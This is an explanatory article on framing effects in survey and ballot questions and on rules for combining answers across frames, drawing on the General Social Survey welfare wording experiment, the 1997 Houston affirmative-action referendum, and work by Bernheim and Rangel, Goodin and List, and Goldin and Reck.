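# Asking the same value question under several frames and combining the answers

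## Asking one value question in several ways

A framing effect is a difference in people's answers that comes from how a question is put to them when the options stay the same. Survey researchers have documented such effects for decades. They matter most with value questions, such as how much a government should spend on the poor or whether it should stop a certain kind of speech, because there is no outside record to check the answers against. A pollster or city council that wants to know "what the public wants" has to pick some wording, and where the effect is large, that choice can decide the result. One response is to ask the question in several ways and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Proposed rules differ a good deal, and some critics doubt that any rule could be neutral.

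A frame is one way of posing a question. Frames may differ in their wording, in the order of the answers or of the neighbouring questions, in which answer counts if the respondent does nothing, or in the wider context. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982), a review of work on survey questions, gives an example in which only the question order differed. When interviewers asked first about driving standards in general, 34 percent of respondents said that standards had fallen, compared with 27 percent when the same question followed one about younger drivers. The frames used to ask a question make up its frame set, which had two members in this example.

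### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

Writers on framing usually distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025), a study of how to detect frames by computer, does the same. An equivalence frame restates the same facts in different words, while an emphasis frame draws attention to a different consideration and leaves others in the background.

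"Forbid" and "not allow" are a good example of equivalent wordings, because anyone who forbids a speech does not allow it, and the reverse. *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, by the political scientist Larry Bartels (2003), describes three experiments from the mid-1970s reported by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Between 44 and 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it.

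The classic example of an emphasis effect is a 1950 study by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, which Bartels also describes. They asked half of a national sample whether the United States should let Communist newspaper reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and 36 percent said yes. The other half was first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. Ninety percent said yes, and 73 percent then said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. The question about Communist reporters was worded the same way for both groups, but most of the second group had just endorsed the same right for their own side, so a norm of reciprocity was on their minds.

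News stories can have a similar effect. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which people who read about a Ku Klux Klan rally as a free speech issue were more willing to allow it than people who read about it as a public safety issue.

The two kinds of frame raise somewhat different problems. Reciprocity is a reason, and a person who had overlooked it might be glad of the reminder, so there is at least a case for treating 73 percent as the better figure. Bartels suspects that most observers would. That case is much harder to make for "forbid" over "not allow", because the change in wording adds no new reason.

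### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The recurring example below comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Interviewers tell respondents that the country faces many problems, none of them easy or cheap to solve. They read out a list of spending areas and ask whether "we" are spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each. In 1984 the survey's researchers began varying the names of the areas, giving each version of the list to a random part of the sample.

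The wording made a large difference for one area. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed the first three years of the experiment. In 1985, 19.8 percent of respondents said too little was going to "welfare", and 65.2 percent said too little was going to "assistance to the poor". The figures for 1986 were 23.1 and 62.8 percent. Bartels gives ranges for 1984 to 1986 of 20 to 25 percent for "welfare" and 63 to 65 percent for "assistance to the poor".

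The gap persisted after the mid-1980s. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, followed the experiment through fifteen surveys and found an average gap of 43.7 percentage points. The gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey. According to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, two-thirds of respondents in 2010 still thought that too little was spent on "assistance to the poor".

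Support for most of the other areas on the list changed far less with wording. Smith found practically no difference between "the space exploration program" and "space exploration", or between the longer and shorter names for defence, but "solving the problems of the big cities" drew about 26 points more support than "assistance to big cities". Framing effects therefore vary widely between questions. Not every poll depends heavily on its wording, and even a careful writer cannot always tell which words will matter.

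An earlier article by Smith, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, tests whether "welfare" gets less support because the word is a code for race. Support for spending under either name was correlated with more tolerant racial attitudes to about the same degree, so race cannot easily explain the gap between them. The article suggests that "welfare" also calls up waste and bureaucracy. This fits a more general account in which people answer from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The evidence for that account here is indirect, since it rests on correlations with other survey items and not on respondents' reports of their own thinking.

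Rasinski's results count against the idea that framing effects come from people who are not paying attention or do not know much. The wording effects he found were not confined to people with little education or to political moderates, the groups that researchers had expected to be easiest to sway. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* points out that inattention may even hide part of an effect, because people who barely register the frame cannot respond to it.

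It is also unclear whether this is a single question. If "welfare" makes people think of some programmes and "assistance to the poor" makes them think of others, the two groups answered different questions, and it is unsurprising that their answers differ. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* examines this issue. Bartels regards any attempt to separate the two in substance as "fruitlessly tendentious". Rasinski, by contrast, argues that even small changes of wording can alter what a question means to the person answering it. The example is still useful for comparing rules if we assume that both names refer to the same spending. On that assumption, the pair looks more like a case of emphasis than of pure equivalence.

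To simplify the calculations, from here on we use 23 percent as the share who say "too little" under "welfare" and 64 percent as the share who say it under "assistance to the poor". These illustrative values are close to the observed results but are not the findings of a single year. We also reduce the three answers to two, "too little" and "not too little". The second includes both people who are content with current spending and people who want to cut it, so the 77 percent who choose it under "welfare" may not all want cuts.

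### Who sets the wording: Houston, 1997

Smith warned that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figure might decide that public assistance was safe to cut, and that one who saw only the other figure might make the opposite error. The danger is more direct in a referendum, because voters see one frame and their answer becomes law.

In 1997 Edward Blum and about 20,000 other registered voters in Houston petitioned to amend the city's charter. The amendment said the city "shall not discriminate against, or grant preferential treatment to, any individual or group" on grounds such as race or sex in public employment and contracting. Mayor Bob Lanier thought this kind of wording was misleading. After negotiations with Blum failed, the city council put a different question on the ballot, asking whether to amend the charter "to end the use of Affirmative Action for women and minorities" in the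 city's employment and contracting. Voters rejected the amendment by 55 percent to 45.

Polls before the vote suggest that the petitioners' language might have passed. The Los Angeles Times, in *Houston Thinks Globally in OK of Preferences*, reported that as many as 70 percent of voters supported the measure when it was described as a ban on discrimination, and about 47.5 percent when it was described as a ban on affirmative action. The newspaper gave other reasons for the defeat, including Lanier's campaign against the measure and a high turnout of minority voters for an open mayoral race. No one can know whether the other wording would have passed, but a gap of more than 20 points, from well above half to just below it, makes the choice of wording look decisive.

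Each side claimed its own wording was the honest one. Lanier said the council's version allowed a straight vote on affirmative action, while Blum called it cynical and went to court. A trial judge sided with Blum, voided the result and ordered a new election. In December 1999, Texas's Fourteenth Court of Appeals reversed that judgment and reinstated the result in *Brown v. Blum*. The court accepted that Blum's evidence supported the idea that wording influences voters, but held that this was not the legal issue. State law gave the city discretion over the ballot language as long as it gave voters fair notice of what the measure was about, and the court found that it had.

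That discretion has limits. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court ordered Houston's council to reword another referendum question, on the city's equal rights ordinance, so that people would vote directly for or against the ordinance, according to Justia's summary of *In re Williams*. But a test of fair notice can only remove misleading frames. When two frames both pass, whoever writes the ballot question still chooses between them, and in Houston the two main frames favored opposite outcomes. Blum had offered the council two more versions, one of which openly mentioned that the amendment might end affirmative action in the city's hiring and contracting. The council thus had a small set of frames but no procedure for using more than one.

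### What two survey designs can observe

Anyone who wants to use several frames must first decide which respondents get which frame. A split-ballot design randomly assigns each respondent a single frame. The welfare experiment and the experiments on "forbid" and "not allow" use this design. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a large difference between their answers must come from the frame. Each respondent also answers without having already seen the question in another frame, much as a voter would.

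A split ballot does not show how any one person would have answered under the other frame, so it cannot identify consistent respondents, meaning people who would give the same answer under every frame in the set. With 23 percent answering "too little" under "welfare" and 64 percent under "assistance to the poor", let *a* be the percentage who would give that answer under both names. Then 23 − *a* percent would give it only under "welfare" and 64 − *a* percent only under "assistance to the poor", so 87 − 2*a* percent would switch. Since *a* can be anywhere from 0 to 23, the share who would switch can be anywhere from 41 to 87 percent. The split ballot therefore proves that at least 41 percent of people would change their answer with the frame, but it cannot narrow the range without further assumptions.

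A within-person design, in which each respondent answers under several frames, shows the switching directly. In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), each respondent judged the same video under two descriptions, one involving a home inspector and the other the respondent's sister. The experimenters balanced the order of the descriptions. They wanted to find out whether the first description would influence the judgement made under the second, making the two judgements more similar or more different.

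Carry-over is the main weakness of the design, and it can be serious. In the reporters experiment, a single earlier question doubled support for admitting communist journalists. A person who has just called for more "assistance to the poor" may hear the question about "welfare", see the connection and repeat the answer to avoid looking confused. The researcher would then record consistent answers from someone who would have answered the two questions differently if each had been asked without the other. Balancing the order helps to detect carry-over. An analyst can also use only the first answers, which amount to a split ballot, but this discards the second answers, which were the reason for choosing the design.

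Neither design shows which frame is right. Kalton and Schuman note that when a split ballot asks a factual question, researchers can in principle compare the answers with a record, but when it asks an opinion question, they can only test whether the answers agree. They advise survey researchers to tie any important concept to at least a few questions that differ in form, wording and context. This protects against mistaking the effect of one wording for a finding, but it does not settle what to conclude when the answers conflict. Bartels infers from such conflicts that citizens have attitudes but no definite preferences for a question to uncover.

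### Three ways of handling the answers

One proposal is to accept an option only if it wins a majority under every frame in the set, which makes it a frame-invariant majority. If no option does, the default option takes effect, which usually means keeping the status quo.

Another way to combine the answers is to average them. The organiser computes each option's cross-frame average, which is the weighted mean of its support over the frames, and the option with the highest average wins.

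The remaining proposal lets respondents choose the frame. Each respondent sees all the frames and judges which one should govern their own answer, a judgement called a frame endorsement. The organiser then counts the answer each respondent gives under the frame they endorsed.

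## Accepting only majorities that hold under every frame

The case for requiring a majority under every frame is that nobody can then push an option through by describing it in a flattering way. Suppose a measure's supporters find a wording that gains them 20 points. In an ordinary referendum, those points may decide the result. They do not help if the measure must also win under its opponents' preferred wording, because only its worst result matters. When an option does pass, the losing side cannot blame the wording, since the option won under every frame in the set, including the one they would have picked. Adding slightly reworded versions of a favourable frame does not help either, because the option already had a majority there.

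Requiring a majority under every frame prevents only the supporters of a change from winning by choosing the wording. In Houston, polls showed majority support for the charter amendment when it was described as a ban on discrimination, but not when it was described as a ban on affirmative action. If the city had required a majority under both descriptions, the amendment would have failed, as it did in 1997. Blum, who supported it, could no longer have won through wording, but Lanier, who opposed it, still could have, because he needed only one frame with support below half.

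### The unambiguous choice relation

The rule adapts an idea from welfare economics about people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. Economists usually infer what is better for a person from what the person chooses, but this inference fails if someone picks *x* when *x* is listed first and *y* when *y* is listed first. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to keep inferring what is better from choices, but only from choices that do not conflict.

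They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of available options, and *d* is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner does not treat as relevant to which option is better. The order of a list and the choice of default are examples, so an ancillary condition is much the same thing as a frame. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that the person is willing to choose from *X* under *d*. Then the person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*, written *xP\*y*, if

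*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available.

In words, the person never chooses *y* when they could have *x*.

The relation is incomplete because a person's choices can differ between frames. If a person chooses *x* under one frame and *y* under another, neither *xP\*y* nor *yP\*x* holds, so the relation does not rank the two. This is different from indifference, since the person may care a good deal which one they get. Bernheim and Rangel advise planners to respect choice where it gives clear guidance and to accept the remaining ambiguity.

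Although the relation leaves some pairs unranked, it never contains a cycle. Suppose *xP\*y*, *yP\*z* and *zP\*x*. The person has to choose something from the set of all three, but whatever they choose, another option in the set ranks above it, and the definition rules out such a choice. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank a pair that *P\** leaves unranked without contradicting some choice the person makes. Anyone who wants a fuller ranking therefore has to say that the person chose wrongly under some frame.

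We can adapt the idea to a public by treating the majority answer under each frame as the public's choice under that frame. With two options, the public unambiguously chooses one if it has a majority under every frame. Bernheim and Rangel's own extension to groups is much stricter, since it says one outcome clearly improves on another for a group if every member unambiguously chooses it. The adaptation works best with two options, because with three or more there may be no majority for any option even under a single frame.

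Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, raise two objections to the original relation. Researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame, so they cannot tell whose choices conflict. The relation also gives no information about people whose choices do conflict, and these are the people for whom the frame matters. Applying the relation to majorities solves the first problem, because a split ballot measures support under every frame. But the rule still gives no answer when the majority changes with the frame. Goldin and Reck also show that if frames pull different people in different directions, a majority can prefer one option while a majority picks the other under every frame.

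Adding a frame can only remove verdicts. *P\** likewise ranks fewer pairs as the planner admits more situations. The result therefore depends heavily on which frames the organiser may exclude. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which people misunderstood their options. Their example is a person who chooses *x* after hearing the options described aloud and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read the written part, the planner should go by the choice of *x*. The Texas courts' test of fair notice serves a similar purpose for ballots. Bernheim and Rangel are much more doubtful about siding with whichever option wins under most frames. Anyone can create more variations of a frame, so a count of frames means little, and an unusual frame may be the one that helps people understand the choice.

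### Why the default gains

In the welfare example, 23 percent of respondents answer "too little" when the question uses the word "welfare", and 64 percent do when it uses "assistance to the poor". The other answer gets the remaining 77 and 36 percent. Neither answer has a majority under both names, so there is no verdict. If the default is current spending, spending doesn't change.

Supporters of higher spending need more than half of respondents under both names, while opponents can block them with half under either name. If the gap between the names stayed at 41 points, supporters would need more than 91 percent under "assistance to the poor" to reach a majority under "welfare". Requiring a majority under every frame therefore works like a supermajority requirement whose size depends on the gap between the frames.

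This conflicts with neutrality, a standard condition that a voting rule must treat the options alike. Neutrality is one of the conditions in a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) restates the theorem for a vote between two options. The rule must return a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes, and it must not matter who casts which vote. The rule must also be neutral. Extra votes must never hurt an option, and one person changing sides must be enough to break a tie. May showed that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

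Let *f*(*v*) be the outcome for a list of votes *v*, where a vote for one option is 1 and a vote for the other is −1. Neutrality requires that *f*(−*v*) = −*f*(*v*), so if every voter changes sides, the outcome must reverse.

The rule fails this test in the welfare example. Suppose everyone reversed their answer under both names. "Too little" would then have 77 percent under "welfare" and 36 percent under "assistance to the poor", the same support the other answer had before. Current spending won with those numbers, so neutrality requires higher spending to win with them too. But neither answer has a majority under both names, so spending again stays the same. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes rules that violate neutrality as having "preconceived rankings" built into them, such as a preference for the status quo.

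The bias comes from the default, not from requiring a majority under every frame. Goodin and List draw the same distinction for ordinary supermajorities. They call a rule asymmetrical if one option wins automatically unless the other reaches the higher threshold. Under a symmetrical rule, either option must reach the threshold to win, and the result is a tie if neither does. They quote the political theorist Brian Barry, who complained of asymmetrical rules that the status quo could not have got the required majority either. This is true of current spending in the example, since only 36 percent rejected an increase under "assistance to the poor".

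No redesign can fully remove the difficulty. Goodin and List prove that a voting rule cannot be symmetrical, give minorities a veto and avoid ties when one option has more votes. A similar conflict arises if losing under any one frame vetoes an option. When a majority backs *x* under one frame and *y* under another, both options are vetoed, so the organiser must either leave the matter open or favour one of them.

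### How often several frames agree

The welfare gap is unusually large, but much smaller effects can also prevent a verdict. Suppose support for an option averages 54 percent over a large pool of frames and is normally distributed across them with a standard deviation of 6 points. Because 50 percent is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average, a randomly drawn frame produces a majority for the option about 75 percent of the time. The chance that five independently drawn frames all do so is that probability to the fifth power, or about 23 percent.

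| Frames drawn | All show a majority for the option with 54 percent | All show a majority for the other option | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| 3 | 42% | 2% | 57% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | 77% |
| 10 | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |

In the table, the less popular option wins a quarter of the time with one frame and almost never with five. But with five frames, more than three-quarters of attempts end without a verdict. For all five to agree on the more popular option 90 percent of the time, that option would need an average share of about 62 percent.

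If the five frames are close paraphrases, their results will tend to move together, and the chance of agreement will be between 23 and 75 percent. Sampling error reduces the chance of agreement. If a pollster divides 1,000 respondents equally among the five frames, random variation in each group of 200 lowers the 23 percent to about 19. An organiser who adds frames to cover more points of view thus makes a verdict less likely, even when public opinion leans clearly to one side.

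Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows a related problem with a close relative of *P\**. A small amount of disagreement across frames can make every allocation of goods Pareto optimal, so that no change counts as improving things for some people without leaving anyone else worse off. Naik and Reck (2024) describe a less drastic way to handle disagreement. A cautious planner who does not know which frame reveals a person's true preferences can rate a policy lower when judgments of its benefits differ across frames, and still compare it with other policies.

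### Replies to the charge of bias

One reply is that some decisions ought to favour the status quo. Goodin and List note that supermajorities commonly serve this purpose. Criminal juries must be unanimous or nearly so because we presume that defendants are innocent, and an amendment to the US Constitution needs the consent of three-quarters of the states. Similarly, someone who supported Blum's amendment could still accept that a text should not enter the city charter if it loses its majority once voters hear "affirmative action". The argument is stronger for irreversible decisions, because voters can later correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval.

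This defence works much better for constitutional questions than for spending on the poor, which a legislature can revise from one budget to the next. Keeping the status quo can also do permanent harm, for instance to a family that goes without help in the meantime. Nor does the rule become stricter as the stakes rise. In the General Social Survey, renaming space exploration barely changed support for it, so a bare majority could approve an expensive mission that nobody could undo. A small, reversible grant to big cities would have to overcome a gap of about 26 points between wordings. A fixed two-thirds threshold would fit the stakes better, but under a single frame, whoever writes the question could still look for a wording that wins the missing votes. Guarding against irreversible mistakes and against manipulated wording are separate aims, and a charter amendment may call for both.

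Another reply is that "no verdict" can be a good result. A pollster needs no default and can report that most people want more "assistance to the poor" and that most do not want more "welfare". This report is neutral between the options and more informative than either figure alone. A government can also sometimes act on a lack of verdict without treating it as a win for one side. Goodin and List imagine a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. The state licenses the drug as a treatment only if it is 90 percent certain that the drug works, and bans it only if it is 90 percent certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell the drug as a folk remedy without official approval. But many decisions have no such middle course, such as passing a budget, where the legislature has to settle on some amount.

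A lottery between the two options would restore neutrality by giving each the same chance whenever the frames disagreed. But it discards a lot of information. In the five-frame calculation, the option with 54 percent support wins outright 23 percent of the time and also wins half of the lotteries, for a total of about 62 percent. Asking the question once, under a random frame, would select it 75 percent of the time. A lottery also gives the losing side a reason to search for one favourable frame, since finding it would turn certain defeat into an even chance.

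A second vote would let people reconsider after learning that the results differed between frames. But if the second ballot used only one wording, its result could again depend on that wording. For ordinary supermajorities, Goodin and List propose letting judges settle the matter by extrapolation or, in a federal system, passing it down to a lower level of government. Either could work where the institutions exist, but the smaller body making the decision would also have to consider the question under some frame.

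### When there is no status quo

All of this assumes that everyone can tell what the default is. Goodin and List point out that in a federation such as the European Union, the status quo differs between member states, so making one country's policy the default for all would be arbitrary. A new question may have no status quo. If a city receives an unexpected grant and residents must choose between a library and a park, "no change" would mean leaving the money in the bank, which perhaps nobody wants.

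Current spending on the poor, if used as the default, could mean last year's sum in dollars, the same sum adjusted for inflation, or spending under the existing eligibility rules, which rises when more people are out of work. If prices rise by 3 percent, a fixed dollar amount buys less. If the legal authority to spend has expired, doing nothing means spending nothing. When the frames disagree, the default becomes the policy, so the same answers can lead to different policies depending on which version is used. An organiser who uses the rule should therefore fix the default before collecting any answers and justify it separately.

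Barry concludes that we should use a simple majority when nobody can give a reason for favouring one side. That is sensible when there is only one question, but if two frames produce opposite majorities, the organiser still needs some other way to combine the results.

### Presentation order and approval ballots

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, prove that no useful counting method can cancel the effect of one kind of frame, the order in which voters see the options. Such a method would take much less work than combining answers from several frames, because the question would need to be asked only once. They study approval ballots, on which voters may approve as many options as they like. Under the most familiar counting rule, the option with the most approvals wins.

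In this model, each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and a fixed view of which ones are acceptable. The voter considers the options one at a time and approves each one that is acceptable and better than everything they have approved so far. They never take an approval back. A good option that comes early therefore sets a high standard, or anchor, for the options after it.

Their example has five voters and two projects competing for city funding. Two voters prefer project *a* and three prefer project *b*, but all five find both acceptable. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and *b* wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees *a* first, the two who prefer *a* approve it and reject *b*. The other three approve *a*, because it is acceptable and they have seen nothing better, and then approve *b* as well. Now *a* wins by five to three, although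 nobody's ranking has changed. The final row of the table shows the result under the same assumptions when everyone sees *b* first.

| Order of presentation | Approvals for *a* | Approvals for *b* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter sees their favourite first | 2 | 3 | *b* |
| Everyone sees *a* first | 5 | 3 | *a* |
| Everyone sees *b* first | 2 | 5 | *b* |

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a counting rule anchor-proof if the order of presentation never changes the winners, whatever the voters' preferences. They prove that only constant rules, which give the same result whatever the ballots contain, are anchor-proof. If a rule is not constant, two sets of ballots must give different outcomes. When the ballots in one set are replaced with those in the other, one voter at a time, some voter's replacement must change the outcome. This pivotal voter always has two possible ballots that lead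 to different outcomes and share at least one approved option. If the voter ranks that shared option first and finds all the others acceptable, one order of presentation would lead the voter to cast the first ballot and another order would lead to the second. Order alone can therefore change the outcome, even if only one voter is prone to anchoring.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou accept that randomising the order may reduce the effect on average, but they want robustness in every instance. Randomised procedures can also raise doubts about an election's transparency, uniformity and legitimacy. In the example, tossing a coin to decide which project everyone sees first would give both projects an equal chance, but the toss would then decide the winner. A city holds each vote only once, so it would be little comfort to supporters of *b* who lost the toss that they would win half the time if the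 vote were repeated. This is also a good argument for the frame-invariant rule, under which an unlucky draw from the frame set cannot make the wrong side win.

The theorem does not rule out accepting only majorities that hold under every frame, because Fioravanti and Terzopoulou consider only methods that use one ballot per voter, cast under one order. An organiser who collects ballots under several orders has more information. In the example, *a* wins when everyone sees *a* first and *b* wins when everyone sees *b* first, so requiring a win under both orders produces no winner. A project with enough support would still win. If four of the five voters ranked *a* first and no more than three found any other project acceptable, *a* would win under every order, since voters in the model always approve their favourite. But ten projects can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, too many to test,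 so any practical set of frames would be a small sample of them.

The model also leaves out voters who read the whole list before marking anything or who go back and change their answers. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which a pivotal voter is given an unlucky or carefully chosen order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou show that under standard approval voting, an organiser who knows nothing about the voters' preferences cannot safely manipulate the result. "Safely" means that the organiser's chosen order must do at least as well as every other order in every possible case, so the result does not rule out manipulation by an organiser who is willing to gamble. Organisers also seem unlikely to be completely ignorant in practice. In some cases they need to know only how many voters rank each option first, which an ordinary opinion poll could reveal.

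## Counting only people who answer the same way under every frame

Even when the majority changes with the frame, many respondents may give the same answer under every frame. An organiser could count only these respondents and accept the more common answer among them. This count produces a winner unless the two answers tie, so it doesn't need a default option, unlike the search for a frame-invariant majority.

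A split ballot does not show who is consistent. In 2020, Goldin and Reck showed in the *Journal of Political Economy* that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can work out how many people are consistent, and what they favour, without identifying any of them.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption, which Goldin and Reck call frame separability, is that a person's preference between the options does not depend on the frame. In their example, someone picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it is not a frame. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" satisfy the assumption only if both names refer to the same spending.

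Frame exogeneity means that the frame a person receives is unrelated to how that person would answer. A split ballot meets this condition by assigning frames at random.

Under the consistency principle, we infer preference from choice, as economists usually do, but only for people who would choose the same option under every frame. The principle fails when someone makes the same mistake under every frame. For example, a respondent who greatly overestimates current spending on the poor might say "not too little" under both names because of that error.

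Frame monotonicity assumes that a frame shifts everyone it affects in the same direction. It allows for people who say "too little" only when they hear "assistance to the poor", but not for people who say it only when they hear "welfare". The formula depends on this assumption, which is the most fragile of the four.

### The formula

Let *Y*(0) be an option's support under the less favourable frame and *Y*(1) its support under the more favourable one. By monotonicity, anyone who supports the option under the less favourable frame would also support it under the other. *Y*(0) is therefore the share of all respondents who support it consistently. Similarly, anyone who rejects it under the more favourable frame would reject it under both, so 1 − *Y*(1) is the share who reject it consistently. Together these two groups contain every consistent respondent, and the option's share among them is

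*Y*(0) / (*Y*(0) + 1 − *Y*(1)).

Goldin and Reck give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out to refuse. The 40 percent who opt in and the 35 percent who opt out all choose against the default, so 75 percent of customers are consistent. Of these, 40/75, or about 53 percent, favour sharing their data.

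In the welfare example, 23 percent say "too little" under the less favourable name and 36 percent say "not too little" under the more favourable one. That makes 59 percent consistent, of whom 23/59, or about 39 percent, say "too little". The other 41 percent switch. Without assuming monotonicity, 41 percent is the smallest share of switchers compatible with the split ballot.

The count is neutral between the options, since reversing everyone's answers would raise "too little" from 39 to 61 percent of the consistent respondents. An option wins whenever its average support under the two frames is above half, so the count picks the same winner as averaging, but by a different margin. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting consistent voters may be best when a referendum needs a supermajority.

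The estimate is less precise than an ordinary poll result. With 1,000 respondents split evenly between the two names, the 39 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, compared with about 3 for a single question put to the whole sample. The margin is larger when fewer people answer consistently.

With more than two frames, a person must give the same answer under all of them to count as consistent. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows that if the frames can be ranked by how strongly they pull people towards an option, the analyst needs only the results from the two most extreme frames to count the consistent people.

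### Estimating what everyone else prefers

An organiser who wants to know what the whole public prefers must also account for the people who switch. Under the four assumptions, the share of the public that prefers an option lies between *Y*(0), if none of the switchers prefer it, and *Y*(1), if all of them do. In the welfare example the range is 23 to 64 percent, so the data do not show which answer most people prefer.

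An analyst can narrow the range by adjusting for traits that the survey records, such as age or income. The analyst applies the formula to each group separately, assuming that the people in a group who switch have the same mix of preferences as those who do not, and then averages the results, weighting each group by its size. Suppose half the respondents in the welfare sample are older and half are younger, with the following invented figures.

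| | "Too little" under "welfare" | "Too little" under "assistance to the poor" | Consistent | "Too little" among the consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 16% | 36% | 80% | 20% |
| Younger | 30% | 92% | 38% | 79% |
| Everyone | 23% | 64% | 59% | 39% |

Older respondents are about twice as likely to be consistent, so they have about twice as much influence on the overall figure of 39 percent. Giving the two age groups equal weight raises it to about 49 percent, a large correction from a single trait. The new figure is right only if, among people of the same age, switching answers between frames is unrelated to preference.

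Goldin and Reck also propose a "decision quality instrument", a change in the conditions of the choice that makes people more consistent without changing what they want, such as easing time pressure or simplifying a form. An experimenter can instead make people less consistent, for instance by having them memorise a ten-digit number first.

In the privacy example, suppose simpler controls change the permission rates to 45 percent under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out. The share of customers who answer consistently rises by 20 points, from 75 to 95 percent. Consistent supporters of sharing rise by only 5 points, from 40 to 45 percent of all customers, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers favour sharing. Support for sharing among all consistent customers therefore falls from 53 to 47 percent, and sharing loses its majority.

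This hypothetical example shows that a majority among consistent people can disappear when better conditions make more people consistent. For a value question, it is harder to find a way to make more people consistent without changing their preferences. More time or a short discussion might make respondents more consistent, but a discussion of poverty could also change their view of how much to spend on it. The newly consistent people would then be reporting a new preference rather than the one they had before.

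### Pension enrolment at an American firm

Goldin and Reck tested the method on data from a large American health care and insurance company, data that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had already analysed. Until April 1998, new employees joined the company's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the company enrolled them automatically at 3 percent of salary unless they opted out. In both periods it added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary.

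Among 4,185 employees who joined in the year before the change, 49.1 percent took part in the plan, compared with 85.9 percent of 5,702 who joined in the year after. By the formula, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the others.

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
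|---|---|
| Separability, exogeneity and the consistency principle only | 35.0–100% |
| Monotonicity as well | 49.1–85.9% |
| Monotonicity, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enrol as the others | 49.1–77.7% |
| Monotonicity, and switching is unrelated to preference among employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Monotonicity, and within each such group employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

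The two single figures in the table are based on quite different accounts of why people follow a default. Both show a clear majority of the workforce in favour of enrolment, though a smaller one than the 77.7 percent found among consistent employees. The account based on stakes implies that only 56 percent of the people who switch want to enrol.

The assumptions may not hold here. The company did not assign employees to the two schemes at random, and the later recruits were somewhat younger and lower paid, although Goldin and Reck regard the two groups as similar. Employees might also have read automatic enrolment as advice from their employer, which could have changed what they wanted. As evidence against this, Goldin and Reck point out that people hired under the old scheme did not move their contributions to the new default rate.

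Monotonicity would fail if some employees enrolled only when they had to sign up themselves. Participation was higher under automatic enrolment in every group defined by pay, age, sex and race, as monotonicity implies. But a group's average can rise even if a few of its members enrol only when they have to sign up, so this check could refute monotonicity but not prove it.

### When frames pull people in different directions

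If some people respond to a frame in the opposite way from everyone else, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent respondents. Suppose 10 percent of the public would say "too little" only under "welfare". They are among the 23 percent who say "too little" under "welfare", so only 13 percent of the public would say it under both names. They are also among the 36 percent who say "not too little" under "assistance to the poor", so only 26 percent would say that under both. The true share of consistent respondents who say "too little" is then 13/(13 + 26), or a third, rather than the formula's 39 percent.

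The error does not change which answer wins, because the same number of contrary respondents must be subtracted from each side. Goldin and Reck prove that this holds in general. The formula can err only by putting the result too close to 50 percent, so an option that leads among the apparently consistent also leads among the truly consistent. "Not too little" therefore wins among the truly consistent whether or not monotonicity holds, provided someone is consistent.

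The wider public can differ from the people who answer the same way under every frame. Suppose a city wants to build a hospital and pay for it by raising both bus fares and parking charges. One ballot question mentions the bus fares and the other mentions the parking charges. Drivers who would oppose the plan if they thought about parking say yes to the first question, and bus passengers who would oppose it if they thought about fares say yes to the second.

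| Group | Share of voters | Question mentioning bus fares | Question mentioning parking charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the plan | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Drivers | 40% | Yes | No |
| Bus passengers | 40% | No | Yes |

The plan gets 60 percent under each question, even though 80 percent of voters oppose it. A split ballot would show no framing effect, and the formula would imply that everyone is consistent, when only a fifth of voters are. The plan would pass if it needed a majority under every frame. It would also pass if only the consistent voters were counted, since they all support it.

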